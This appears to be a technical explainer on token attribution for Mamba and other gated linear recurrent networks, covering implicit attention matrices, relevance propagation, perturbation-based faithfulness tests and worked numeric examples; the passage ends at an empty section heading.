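# Implicit attention matrices and relevance propagation for explaining the outputs of Mamba and other gated linear recurrent networks

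## What does it mean to attribute a selective state-space model's output to its input tokens?

Mamba is a neural network architecture for processing sequences such as text, audio and DNA. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. It is a selective state-space model, a recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size memory and computes from each new input how to update that memory. The computation needed to run it grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas the computation in a transformer's attention layers grows with the square of the length. In Gu and Dao's tests, a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Developers have since put layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, into large hybrid models, according to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), which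 describes the third version of the architecture.

A token attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. If a Mamba model labels a film review as negative, for example, the scores are meant to show which words were responsible. In a transformer, the attention weights between pairs of tokens are an obvious, though imperfect, place to start, but Mamba doesn't compute such weights. Two lines of work try to recover this information anyway. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) rewrites the recurrence as an attention-like matrix, and *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) passes the output score backwards through the network. Both depend on the details of what a Mamba layer does to its input.

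### The selective scan

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers. (In a vision model the tokens are small patches of the image.) Each coordinate of the vector is a channel, so a sequence of L tokens with D channels is a table with L rows and D columns. Mamba runs its recurrence down each column separately. Within one channel the input is a list of single numbers $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and the layer keeps a state $h_t$ of N numbers, which starts at zero. The selective scan is the recurrence

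$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $A_t$ shrinks the old state, $B_t$ writes the current input into it, and $C_t$ turns the state into an output. $A_t$ is diagonal, so each of the N numbers in the state decays at its own rate without mixing with the others.

Earlier state-space models used the same three coefficients at every step. Gu and Dao's change was to compute them from the input, which is why they are worth a name of their own, the selection coefficients. The calculation at position t starts from the whole vector of the token there, with all its channels. Two linear projections of that vector give $C_t$ and a second vector $b_t$, each of length N, and every channel uses the same pair. A third projection, plus a learned bias, goes through the softplus function (a smooth function whose output is always positive) and gives a step size $\Delta_t$ for each channel.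 The layer then sets

$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t b_t,$$

where $A$ is a learned matrix with negative diagonal entries that stays the same for every input.

The step size largely determines how much of the old state a channel keeps and how much of the new input it adds. Take a channel with a single number in its state, with $A = -1$ and $b_t = 1$. A step size of 0.1 gives $A_t \approx 0.90$ and $B_t = 0.1$, so the channel keeps about nine-tenths of the old state and adds little of the new input. A step size of 2 gives $A_t \approx 0.14$ and $B_t = 2$, so the current token largely replaces the old state.

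Gu and Dao's paper gives the zero-order hold formula, $B_t = A^{-1}(\exp(\Delta_t A) - I)\,b_t$, but Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code for both Mamba and Mamba-2 uses the simpler $\Delta_t b_t$. In the example above, the two formulas nearly agree at a step size of 0.1 (0.095 against 0.1) but not at 2 (0.86 against 2). Anyone calculating contributions inside a trained model therefore needs the formula in the code.

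The synthetic task Selective Copying gives some idea of how much the input-dependent coefficients matter. A network has to reproduce certain tokens that lie at random positions among filler. Gu and Dao report 99.8% accuracy for a Mamba block with the selective scan, and 56.4% for the same block with an older scan whose coefficients are constant. Input-dependent coefficients complicate attribution because a token contributes the number $x_t$ but also sets the coefficients, and through $A_t$ it affects how much of every earlier token remains in the state. A method that tracks only the contribution through $x_t$ misses part of the token's influence.

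### The block around the scan

The scan sits in the middle of a larger unit, the Mamba block, and a model is a stack of these blocks. Each block performs the following operations in order:

1. A linear layer maps each token's vector to two wider vectors, one for the main branch and one for the gate. Gu and Dao double the number of channels here.
2. In the main branch, a short causal convolution mixes each position with a few positions just before it.
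3. The SiLU activation follows, which multiplies each number by its own logistic sigmoid: $x \cdot \sigma(x)$.
4. The selective scan runs along the sequence.
5. The gate vector goes through its own SiLU, and the block multiplies the scan's output by the result, number by number.
6. A second linear layer brings the product back to the original width.
7. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output.

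Normalisation layers sit between blocks. Of all these operations, only the convolution and the scan move information between positions. The gate can only suppress or amplify what arrives at its own position. In the text classifiers that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied, the prediction comes from the vector at the last position, so information from earlier words can reach it only through convolutions and scans.

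### What attention exposes and a fixed-size state hides

Transformers move information between positions by softmax attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the whole architecture. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It takes the dot product of every query with every key, divides by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which turns each row of results into positive weights that sum to one:

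$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha V.$$

The entry in row i and column j of $\alpha$ is the weight of the value from position j in the output at position i. In a language model, a mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero. For a sequence of n tokens the matrix has n² entries, so the computation grows quadratically with n. The network computes this token-to-token table explicitly, so anyone running it can print the weights. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned this as a side benefit, and showed attention heads whose weights seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence.

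Attention weights alone are not token attributions. Each attention matrix belongs to one head in one layer, and a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. The weights are still a starting point for attribution, but the selective scan does not explicitly compute such weights.

A selective state-space model adds the contributions of its input tokens together in its state, so the state alone doesn't show how much each token contributed. Take a one-number state that starts at zero, with $A_t = 0.5$ and $B_t = 1$ at two successive steps. Inputs of 4 and then 1 leave a state of 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. Inputs of 2 and then 2 also leave 3, but the earlier token supplied two-thirds of the state in the first case and one-third in the second. Gu and Dao describe the difference between attention and recurrence as one of compression. During generation, attention stores the whole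 context in a cache that grows with every token, while a recurrent model compresses the context into a state of fixed size. Each token's contribution can still be recovered from a record of the whole run, because the coefficients at every step are available to whoever runs the model. Ali and colleagues used these coefficients to construct an implicit attention matrix for a layer that never computes one.

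### Scoring the inputs

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the problem in general terms in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Given a network with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and several outputs, the goal is to find how much each input contributes to one chosen output S. This output is normally the logit of a class or next token, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. A positive contribution counts as evidence for that output and a negative one as evidence against it. Since a token enters the network as a vector, its contribution is usually the sum of the contributions of the vector's coordinates.

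The cheapest candidate is the derivative of S with respect to each input, which one backward pass delivers for all inputs at once. A derivative measures sensitivity, however, and that can differ a good deal from contribution. Ancona and colleagues use the example of two investments whose total value after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the second looks far more important. If the investor put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the final total and the second for 500. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives exactly these amounts, and that is the method Gradient × Input:

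$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × Input is exact for a linear function but can fail badly for a nonlinear one, because the derivative describes the function only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so Gradient × Input gives x a score of zero, even though only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

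Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input $x'$, which stands for the absence of the features in question. For images they suggest a black image and for text a vector of zeros in place of each token's vector. The method averages the derivative along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one, and multiplies by the distance:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + u\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,du.$$

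In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is correct. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the reference input. One drawback is computing time, which Sundararajan and colleagues put at 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per explanation. The other is that the scores depend on the choice of reference input, and it is not obvious that a vector of zeros represents the absence of a word in a language model.

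Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, needs only one backward pass. It treats the output score as relevance and distributes it backward layer by layer, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs, typically in proportion to their contributions to it. The guiding requirement is conservation, which means that the relevance entering a layer in the backward pass equals the relevance leaving it, so the input scores sum to the output. Bach and colleagues showed that conservation does not guarantee sensible scores. If an output of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1, the scores 3 and −1 conserve it, but so do 1.5 and 0.5, which come from dividing the 2 according to absolute size and hide that one input lowered the output. In networks whose activations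 are all piecewise linear, basic LRP gives the same scores as Gradient × Input, according to a derivation in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). Mamba is not such a network, because it uses the SiLU activation and multiplies input-dependent quantities by one another. Gradient × Input breaks conservation at those operations, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed propagation rules for them.

### Testing whether the scores are right

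These methods can give different scores for the same prediction, and plausible scores may still misdescribe the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful explanation need not match human intuition. For example, if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation highlights the water.

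The true contributions are unknown, so researchers usually evaluate attributions with perturbation tests. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) worked out the standard procedure for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They ranked small squares of the image by relevance, replaced them one by one with random pixels, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the classifier's score fell. A good ranking should produce a steep drop. Later work adds a second run in the opposite order, in which a good ranking should keep the score high for as long as possible. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues subtract the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve to get the perturbation gap, where higher is better.

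Consider an input of four tokens for which the logit of the predicted class is 4. Removing the tokens one by one gives these values:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, most relevant first | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Logit, least relevant first | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |

The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so each removal covers a quarter of it, and straight lines join the points. The area under the first curve is 0.25 × (4/2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0/2) = 0.925. The area under the second is 0.25 × (4/2 + 3.8 + 3.5 + 3 + 0/2) = 3.075. The perturbation gap is 3.075 − 0.925 = 2.15. If the attribution method had ranked the tokens in exactly the reverse order, the gap would have been −2.15. A random ranking should give a gap near zero on average, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured −0.001 for one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

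The example is simpler than real cases because each token adds a fixed amount to the logit (3, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2), no matter when it is removed. In a real network, the effect of removing one token depends on which others are still there. In both cases, the gap depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can get their sizes quite wrong without being penalized. The gap is also measured in logits, so a model whose logits are all twice as large has twice the gap with no better explanation, which makes comparisons between models risky. Comparing papers is risky too, because Ali and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy as they removed pixels, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tracked the logit.

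A more basic difficulty is choosing what should replace a removed token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked pixels with zeros, which produces images unlike any in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a score may drop after such a change simply because the altered input is unlike those used in training. In Mamba, a zeroed token also still affects the state, because the learned bias keeps the step size positive when the scan's input at that position is zero, and the contributions of earlier tokens decay a little further. Running both orders helps somewhat, since unnatural inputs distort both curves and part of the distortion cancels in the subtraction.

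Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a stricter standard. They count an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention and the model was trained with that kind of intervention. Their own language model was trained on text with masked tokens, so masking meets the second condition. Perturbation tests that replace tokens with zeros in an ordinary Mamba model would not meet this standard, so it seems right to treat small differences in their results with some suspicion.

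Even if tokens could be removed perfectly, there would be more than one reasonable way to test an explanation. One can keep only the top-ranked tokens and check whether the prediction holds (sufficiency), or delete them and check whether it changes (comprehensiveness). If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that picks out only "awful" does well on the first test and poorly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The perturbation gap combines them, because the least-relevant-first curve measures sufficiency and the most-relevant-first curve measures comprehensiveness, so one can't tell from the gap alone which criterion a method did well on.

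## How can a selective scan be written as an attention matrix?

A selective scan merges all the inputs it has received into one state. For given selection coefficients, however, the state is a linear function of those inputs, so substituting each step of the recurrence into the next separates them again. Starting from a state of zero, the first three steps are

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= B_1 x_1,\\
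h_2 &= A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2,\\
h_3 &= A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3.
\end{aligned}
$$

At every step, each input already in the state picks up one more factor of A, and the new input joins without one. Multiplying the state at position i by $C_i$ then gives the output as a weighted sum of inputs, and this is how Ali and colleagues arrive at their implicit attention matrix:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j.$$

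When i and j are equal, the product has no factors and counts as one. Entries with j greater than i are zero, because a token cannot affect outputs that come before it. For three tokens the matrix is

$$
\alpha = \begin{pmatrix}
C_1 B_1 & 0 & 0\\
C_2 A_2 B_1 & C_2 B_2 & 0\\
C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 & C_3 A_3 B_2 & C_3 B_3
\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The equation $y = \alpha x$ is exact for the scan-only matrix, which leaves out the convolution, activation and gate that surround the scan in a Mamba block. Trained layers also add a learned multiple of the current input to the scan's output, which changes only the diagonal of the matrix, adding the same constant to every entry there. Bhattacharya (2026) includes this term in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, while Ali and colleagues omit it.

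### A three-token example

Take one channel with a single number in its state and the inputs x = (2, −1, 1). Let $A_2 = 0.5$, $A_3 = 0.8$, B = (1, 0.5, 0.25) and $C_3 = 2$. The last row of the matrix then gives the third output:

| Token | Input | Weight in row 3 | Contribution to $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | +0.5 |

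The contributions add up to 1.3. Running the recurrence directly gives the same answer. The state is 2 after the first token, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 after the second, and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65 after the third. The output is then 2 × 0.65 = 1.3.

Tokens 1 and 2 have equal weights, yet the first raises the output by 1.6 and the second lowers it by 0.8. Anyone who took the row itself as the explanation would call the two equally important and would miss that they work in opposite directions. A weight is the amount of output per unit of input, and the contribution is the weight times the input. (Even the contribution takes the coefficients as given, although the tokens themselves helped to set them.)

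The full matrix has L² entries for every channel, which brings back the quadratic scaling that Mamba was designed to avoid. But explaining a single prediction often takes only one row, and Ali and colleagues point out that a running product can compute it with fewer operations. In the example, the product starts at $C_3 = 2$, and multiplying by $B_3$ gives the third weight, 0.5. Multiplying the 2 by $A_3$ gives 1.6, and multiplying that by $B_2$ gives the second weight, 0.8. Multiplying the 1.6 by $A_2$ gives 0.8, and multiplying that by $B_1$ gives the first weight. For one row in one channel, the number of operations then grows with L × N, instead of L² × N when every product is computed from scratch.

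### Queries, keys and elapsed time

The factors of $\alpha_{ij}$ come from different tokens. $C_i$ depends on the token at the receiving position, $B_j$ on the token that supplies the input, and the product of decays on every token after j, up to and including i. Substituting $A_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$ and $B_j = \Delta_j b_j$ turns the product of exponentials into the exponential of a sum:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \underbrace{C_i}_{\text{query}}\; \underbrace{\exp\Big(A \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta_k\Big)}_{\text{accumulated decay}}\; \underbrace{\Delta_j\, b_j}_{\text{key}}.$$

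Ali and colleagues read $C_i$ as a query and $\Delta_j b_j$ as a key, by analogy with a transformer, which makes the input $x_j$ the value. The factor between the query and the key has no counterpart in standard attention. It depends only on the sum of the step sizes, which works like elapsed time. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) places the tokens at points on a time axis, with $\Delta_k$ as the gap before token k. A larger step size means more time between a token and all earlier ones, so the earlier tokens fade more.

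With A = −1, the decays of 0.5 and 0.8 in the example correspond to step sizes of about 0.693 and 0.223. The step sizes sum to 0.916, and exp(−0.916) ≈ 0.4, which is the product of the two decays.

In their 2024 preprint, Ali and colleagues mistakenly printed A outside the exponential in this formula. In the example, that would give exp(0.916) × (−1) = −2.5 instead of 0.4, and the first token's weight would be −5 instead of 0.8. Influence would also grow with elapsed time instead of shrinking. The version they published in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, has A inside the exponential.

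Both versions then simplify the formula by replacing the softplus function with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Under this approximation, a token with a negative step-size projection has a step size of zero, so the scan skips it and leaves the state unchanged. This helps explain selection, but the approximation can be quite inaccurate. If the projection is −2, for instance, softplus gives a step size of 0.127, and with A = −1 the state shrinks by 12%. Ten such tokens in a row leave 28% of the earlier state, whereas the approximation leaves all of it. The exact formula is hardly any harder to compute, so there is little reason to use the approximate one for attribution.

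The channels of a layer share $C_i$ and $b_j$, so Ali and colleagues conclude that the channels' attention matrices follow a common pattern and differ only through $A$ and the step sizes.

### One matrix for each state coordinate

The state in the example is a single number, but a channel in the released Mamba-1 models has N = 16 of them. Since $A_t$ is diagonal, the weight is a sum with one term for each coordinate m of the state:

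$$\alpha_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m] \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k[m]\Big) B_j[m].$$

Each term defines an L × L matrix, so a channel has N matrices, and their sum is its scan-only matrix. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba, which has 384 channels per layer, with a small vision transformer, which has 3 attention heads. The Mamba has 128 channels for every attention head, or 2,048 matrices per head if each of a channel's 16 coordinates is counted separately. These matrices are less varied than their number suggests, because the channels share their queries and most of what goes into their keys.

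A sum can also hide a good deal. Suppose the channel in the example has a second coordinate with A = −2 in place of −1. The step sizes are the same, so its decays are the squares of the earlier ones, 0.25 and 0.64. Let B be the same as before and let the second entry of $C_3$ be −2. The contributions to $y_3$ are now:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | +1.60 | −0.80 | +0.50 | +1.30 |
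| Coordinate 2 | −0.64 | +0.64 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Both | +0.96 | −0.16 | 0 | +0.80 |

The third token is present in both coordinates, but its total contribution is zero because the two readings cancel. The bottom row holds the contribution of each token, and the right-hand column holds the contribution of each coordinate, $C_i[m]\,h_i[m]$. Both are sums over the same table of terms, so the implicit attention matrix and a decomposition by coordinate summarize the same calculation.

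Bhattacharya uses the second summary to calculate the exact squared error that dropping any set of coordinates would cause in the scan's output, including the effect of cancellations like the one above. The predictions matched the errors in running models to within about one part in a million at the median, over 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of coordinates kept. The calculation is exact for Mamba-1 and for Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of layer. In Mamba-2, a normalisation step after the scan mixes the coordinates, so the decomposition is exact only up to that step.

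The main finding is that the important coordinates change with the text. Bhattacharya kept 8 of the 16 coordinates in each channel and chose them in two ways, once and for all from separate calibration text, or afresh for each passage of 1,024 tokens. At the most affected layer of each model, the fresh choice had roughly half the error of the fixed one. (It had the advantage of access to the very passage on which Bhattacharya then measured the error, so this is a best case.)

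Further tests traced the effect mainly to $b_t$, the part of the key that comes before multiplication by the step size. In the most affected layers of the smallest model, the error of the fresh choice was typically 0.70 times that of the fixed choice. Replacing $b_t$ by its average over the corpus raised this ratio to 0.96, so the advantage almost disappeared. Doing the same to the step sizes instead raised it only to 0.72. This fits the formula, because all coordinates of a channel share one step size, which can favour one coordinate over another only through their different decay rates, whereas $b_t$ can write strongly into one coordinate and hardly at all into the next.

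Bhattacharya also estimated that about two coordinates carry most of a channel's output in the first and last layers, and between five and eight do in the layers around and just past the middle. Every Mamba-1 channel has 16 matrices, so most of them seem to matter little for any given passage.

### How the weights differ from softmax attention

In the preprint, Ali and colleagues called the scan a variant of causal self-attention. In the ACL version they changed this to "causal linear attention", a more accurate term because the scan, like linear attention, has no softmax. Its weights should therefore be read differently from softmax attention weights.

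Unlike softmax weights, the scan's weights can be negative, like those of the second coordinate above, because $C_i$ and $b_j$ can have either sign. A negative weight on a negative input makes a positive contribution, as with token 2 in that coordinate. Pictures of the matrices may not show the signs of the weights or contributions. Ali and colleagues, for example, plotted rescaled absolute values.

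The rows also do not sum to one. The row in the three-token example sums to 2.1, and doubling $C_3$ would double that sum, so a weight of 0.8 is not a share of a total and is hard to compare with a weight in another row or channel. Unlike a softmax row, a row of the scan's matrix can be close to zero throughout if a position has nothing to read from the state. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), which introduced Mamba-2, links the softmax to "attention sinks", which are tokens that receive large weights without being especially informative.

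In a softmax layer, a token between j and i affects the weight of j only through the normalisation of the row, which rescales all the weights equally. In the scan, the influence of j is multiplied by the decay at every later position up to i. Changing only $A_3$ in the example from 0.8 to 0.1 would make the last row (0.1, 0.1, 0.5), so a single token would cut the influence of both earlier ones to an eighth.

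Both weights fall by the same factor, as they always do when the state has only one coordinate. Tokens 1 and 2 have equal weights in row 2 of the example, so they have equal weights in every later row, whatever the later tokens are. A softmax head doesn't have this restriction, since token 1 can have the larger weight for one query and token 2 for the next. Adding coordinates loosens the restriction but doesn't remove it. Dao and Gu show that with N coordinates, every rectangular block of the scan's matrix that lies on or below the diagonal has rank at most N, so all its rows are linear combinations of at most N rows. They call such a matrix N-semiseparable. The rank is limited because everything a channel passes on from the past has to fit into its fixed-size state of N numbers.

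*On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which softmax attention exceeds this limit. If the score in row i and column j is i × j, every row is a multiple of the first, so the score matrix has rank one. After the softmax, the rank equals the number of tokens, however long the sequence is.

### Fixed and input-dependent mixing

S4, an influential state-space model from before Mamba, also has an implicit matrix. Because its coefficients are constant, the formula for the weights reduces to

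$$\alpha_{ij} = C A^{\,i-j} B,$$

so a weight depends only on the distance between the two positions. With A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 2, every token has a weight of 2 at its own position, 1 at the next and 0.5 at the one after that, in every sentence. Multiplying by such a matrix is a convolution, and models of this type used that form for fast training. For attribution the matrix is of limited use on its own, because it is the same for a glowing film review and a scathing one. Only the inputs it multiplies are different.

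In Mamba, the matrix changes with the input sentence, and each channel's matrix also depends on the other channels, because all of them help set the coefficients. Dependence on the input helps explain Mamba's advantage on Selective Copying, since weights that depend only on distance cannot pick out tokens at random positions.

Ali and colleagues use this distinction to classify earlier models. S4 and two close relatives, DSS and S5, mix tokens with fixed weights. GSS and Hyena do too, but they add gates that depend on the input and rescale each position separately. Of the models in the classification, the selective scan is the only one whose weights between different tokens depend on the input, as attention's do. Ali and colleagues suggest that this dependence is crucial for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Other researchers had found Mamba to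 be about as good as transformers at this. The hypothesis is plausible, but Ali and colleagues don't test it.

### Mamba-2 and masked linear attention

Dao and Gu derived the same matrix two months after the preprint by Ali and colleagues, mainly in order to train models faster. For Mamba-2 they simplified the decay, so that all coordinates of a state shrink by the same factor $a_t$, a single number between 0 and 1. That number can then move out of the product between query and key:

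$$\alpha_{ij} = (a_i\, a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1})\; C_i B_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha = M \odot (C B^\top).$$

Here the rows of the matrices C and B are the vectors $C_i$ and $B_j$, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The matrix M holds the products of decays and has zeros above the diagonal. The three-token example fits this form because it has only one coordinate. The last row of M is (0.4, 0.8, 1) and the last row of $CB^\top$ is (2, 1, 0.5), so their entry-by-entry product is again (0.8, 0.8, 0.5).

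If every $a_t$ were one, M would be the ordinary causal mask, with ones on and below the diagonal, and the layer would be causal linear attention. Without a softmax, the layer can multiply keys by values first and keep a running sum, so computation grows linearly with sequence length. Mamba-2 replaces the ones in the mask with decays that depend on the input. Dao and Gu compare these decays to the positional information that transformers add to their tokens, except that here the effective distance depends on the content. The recurrence and the masked attention compute the same function, which Dao and Gu call structured state-space duality.

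Mamba-2 is also simpler to explain in practice because groups of channels, typically 64 or 128, share one matrix, whereas each channel in Mamba-1 has its own. Mamba-3 still fits the pattern, with a slightly more complicated mask. Lahoti and colleagues describe this mask as the product of a decay mask and a two-band mask, which comes from a rule that averages over both ends of each time step.

Mamba-1 is harder to write this way because its coordinates decay at different rates. Hu and colleagues write its matrix as a sum of N masked attention matrices, each with its own decay mask. They also show that a single mask is enough if no decay is exactly zero, which is always true of an exponential. In that case, the decays can be moved into the queries and keys. In the example, the cumulative decays since the first token are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying $C_3$ by 0.4 gives a new query of 0.8, and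 dividing each entry of B by the cumulative decay at its position gives new keys of 1, 1 and 0.625. With an ordinary causal mask, these produce the same row, (0.8, 0.8, 0.5).

This doesn't make Mamba-1 equivalent to Mamba-2 in a way that helps interpretation, because the new queries and keys depend on every token up to their position. We can therefore no longer read a key as a description of its own token. Rochau makes a similar distinction. A change of coordinates that depends on the input so far can remove the decay, but the coefficients may then depend on the entire earlier sequence. If queries and keys must depend only on their own tokens, coordinates with different decay rates may each need a separate mask.

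### Is the scan more expressive than attention?

Ali and colleagues also prove that one channel of a selective scan can express every function that a single attention head can, and that selective scans can express functions that a single head cannot. Both results depend heavily on the assumptions in the proof.

For the first part, they set every decay to one, which leaves $\alpha_{ij} = C_i B_j$, a query times a key. This is causal attention without the softmax. They drop the softmax because they say it is meant to normalise values, not to add expressiveness. The example from Hu and colleagues suggests that it does add expressiveness, since the softmax there turns a rank-one matrix into a full-rank one. Hu and colleagues conclude that no recurrent model with a fixed-size state can reproduce softmax attention exactly. The first part of the theorem therefore holds for linear attention, but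 not for the attention in ordinary transformers.

The second part relies on a counting task. The input is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the output at each position is the number of consecutive ones that end there, so 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 0, 1. The proof ignores the step size and lets $A_t$ be any linear function of the input. Setting $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all equal to $x_t$ then solves the task, because a one adds 1 to the state and a zero erases it. (The recurrence printed in the paper, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, never resets and would count two ones at the end of 1, 0, 1. The argument needs the version given here.)

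A real Mamba channel can only approximate this solution, since $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose A = −1 and the step size is 0.001 whenever the input is a one, with $b_t$ = 1,000 so that each one adds 1 to the state. After 100 ones in a row, the count is about 95 instead of 100. A smaller step size would make the count more accurate, but the theorem requires it to be exact for sequences of every length, and no setting achieves that.

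The proof that an attention head fails at the task also has a gap. The head in the proof has no information about position, so its output at the last token depends on which tokens came earlier but not on their order. It must therefore give the same answer for the sequences 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, which both end in 1 after a 0 and a 1, but the correct final outputs are 2 and 1. The head's queries, keys and values are also single numbers. Transformers normally have information about position, and the proof doesn't show that a head with that information, or with longer vectors, would fail.

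In an appendix to the ACL version, Ali and colleagues claim more cautiously that the selective scan is more expressive than causal linear attention and not strictly less expressive than softmax attention. This is closer to what they proved, but the comparison with softmax attention still depends on a head that has no information about the order of its inputs.

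## How do the convolution and gate enter the matrix, and which other models fit?

The scan-only matrix leaves out the convolution and SiLU activation before the scan, and the gate after it. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to cover these steps by writing each step as a matrix and multiplying the matrices together. The product is the full-block matrix.

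### From the scan to the full block

Take one channel and let u be its list of numbers, one per token, after the block's first linear layer. As a matrix, the causal convolution repeats its filter's weights along the diagonals. With a filter that covers three positions and a sequence of four tokens,

$$
M = \begin{pmatrix}
f_0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
f_1 & f_0 & 0 & 0\\
f_2 & f_1 & f_0 & 0\\
0 & f_2 & f_1 & f_0
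\end{pmatrix}.
$$

(This M has nothing to do with the decay mask of Mamba-2.) If c = Mu is the convolution's output, the SiLU's sigmoid factors $\sigma(c_k)$ form a diagonal matrix Z, and the scan receives ZMu. The scan multiplies this by α. The gate then multiplies position i by $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)$, where $g_i$ is the gate vector's entry for this channel, and these multipliers form another diagonal matrix, W. Altogether,

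$$y = W \alpha Z M\, u = H u, \qquad H_{ij} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i) \sum_{k=j}^{i} \alpha_{ik}\, \sigma(c_k)\, M_{kj}.$$

The sum appears because the convolution copies token j into several positions k, and each copy goes through the scan separately.

Suppose the last row of α is (0.8, 0.8, 0.5), as in the earlier three-token example. Let the filter give weight 1 to the current position and 0.5 to the one before, and let the gate multiply position 3 by 0.5. The inputs u = (2, −1, 1) leave the convolution as 2, 0 and 0.5. Their sigmoids are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.62, so the scan receives 1.76, 0 and 0.31. The last row of H is then:

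| Token | Input | Weight in row 3 of H | Contribution to $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.88 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 | +0.90 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.5) = 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.62 × 1) = 0.16 | +0.16 |

The contributions add up to 0.78, which matches the direct calculation, 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.76 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.31). The scan-only matrix would give the second position no contribution because the scan's input there is zero. But that zero is the sum of +1 from token 1 and −1 from token 2, and the full-block matrix includes both terms.

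Wolf and colleagues leave out the block's first and last linear layers because these mix channels, not positions. As a result, u is one channel of a projected vector, and H alone doesn't connect the output to the token's original vector. They also ignore biases. A bias in the convolution adds a term to the output that doesn't come from any token, so Hu equals the block's output only up to that term. The filter M is the only part of H that doesn't depend on the tokens. The selection coefficients, the sigmoids and the gate all do, but an explanation based on H treats them as fixed coefficients and attributes the output only to u.

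### Which parts of the matrix matter?

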